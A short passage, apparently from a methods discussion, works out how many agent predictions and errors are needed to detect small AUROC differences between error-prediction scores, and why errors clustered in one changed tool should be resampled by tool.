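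Such a test also needs many more errors than most agent studies have. Suppose two scores have AUROCs of about 0.80, their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, and one prediction in ten is wrong. A standard approximation then implies that detecting a lead of 0.03 with 80% power takes about 300 wrong predictions and 2,700 right ones. Detecting a 0.03 drop in the lead between environments takes about twice as many predictions in each environment. A difference of 0.03 is a realistic size to look for, since the combined score's lead with two samples in the Tartu study was 0.03 to 0.07.

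Those numbers assume independent errors. If 300 errors all come from one changed `delete` function, they result from the same outdated expectation and count as little more than one case. The researchers would have to change dozens of tools, include only a few calls to each, and compute the uncertainty by resampling whole tools instead of individual predictions.
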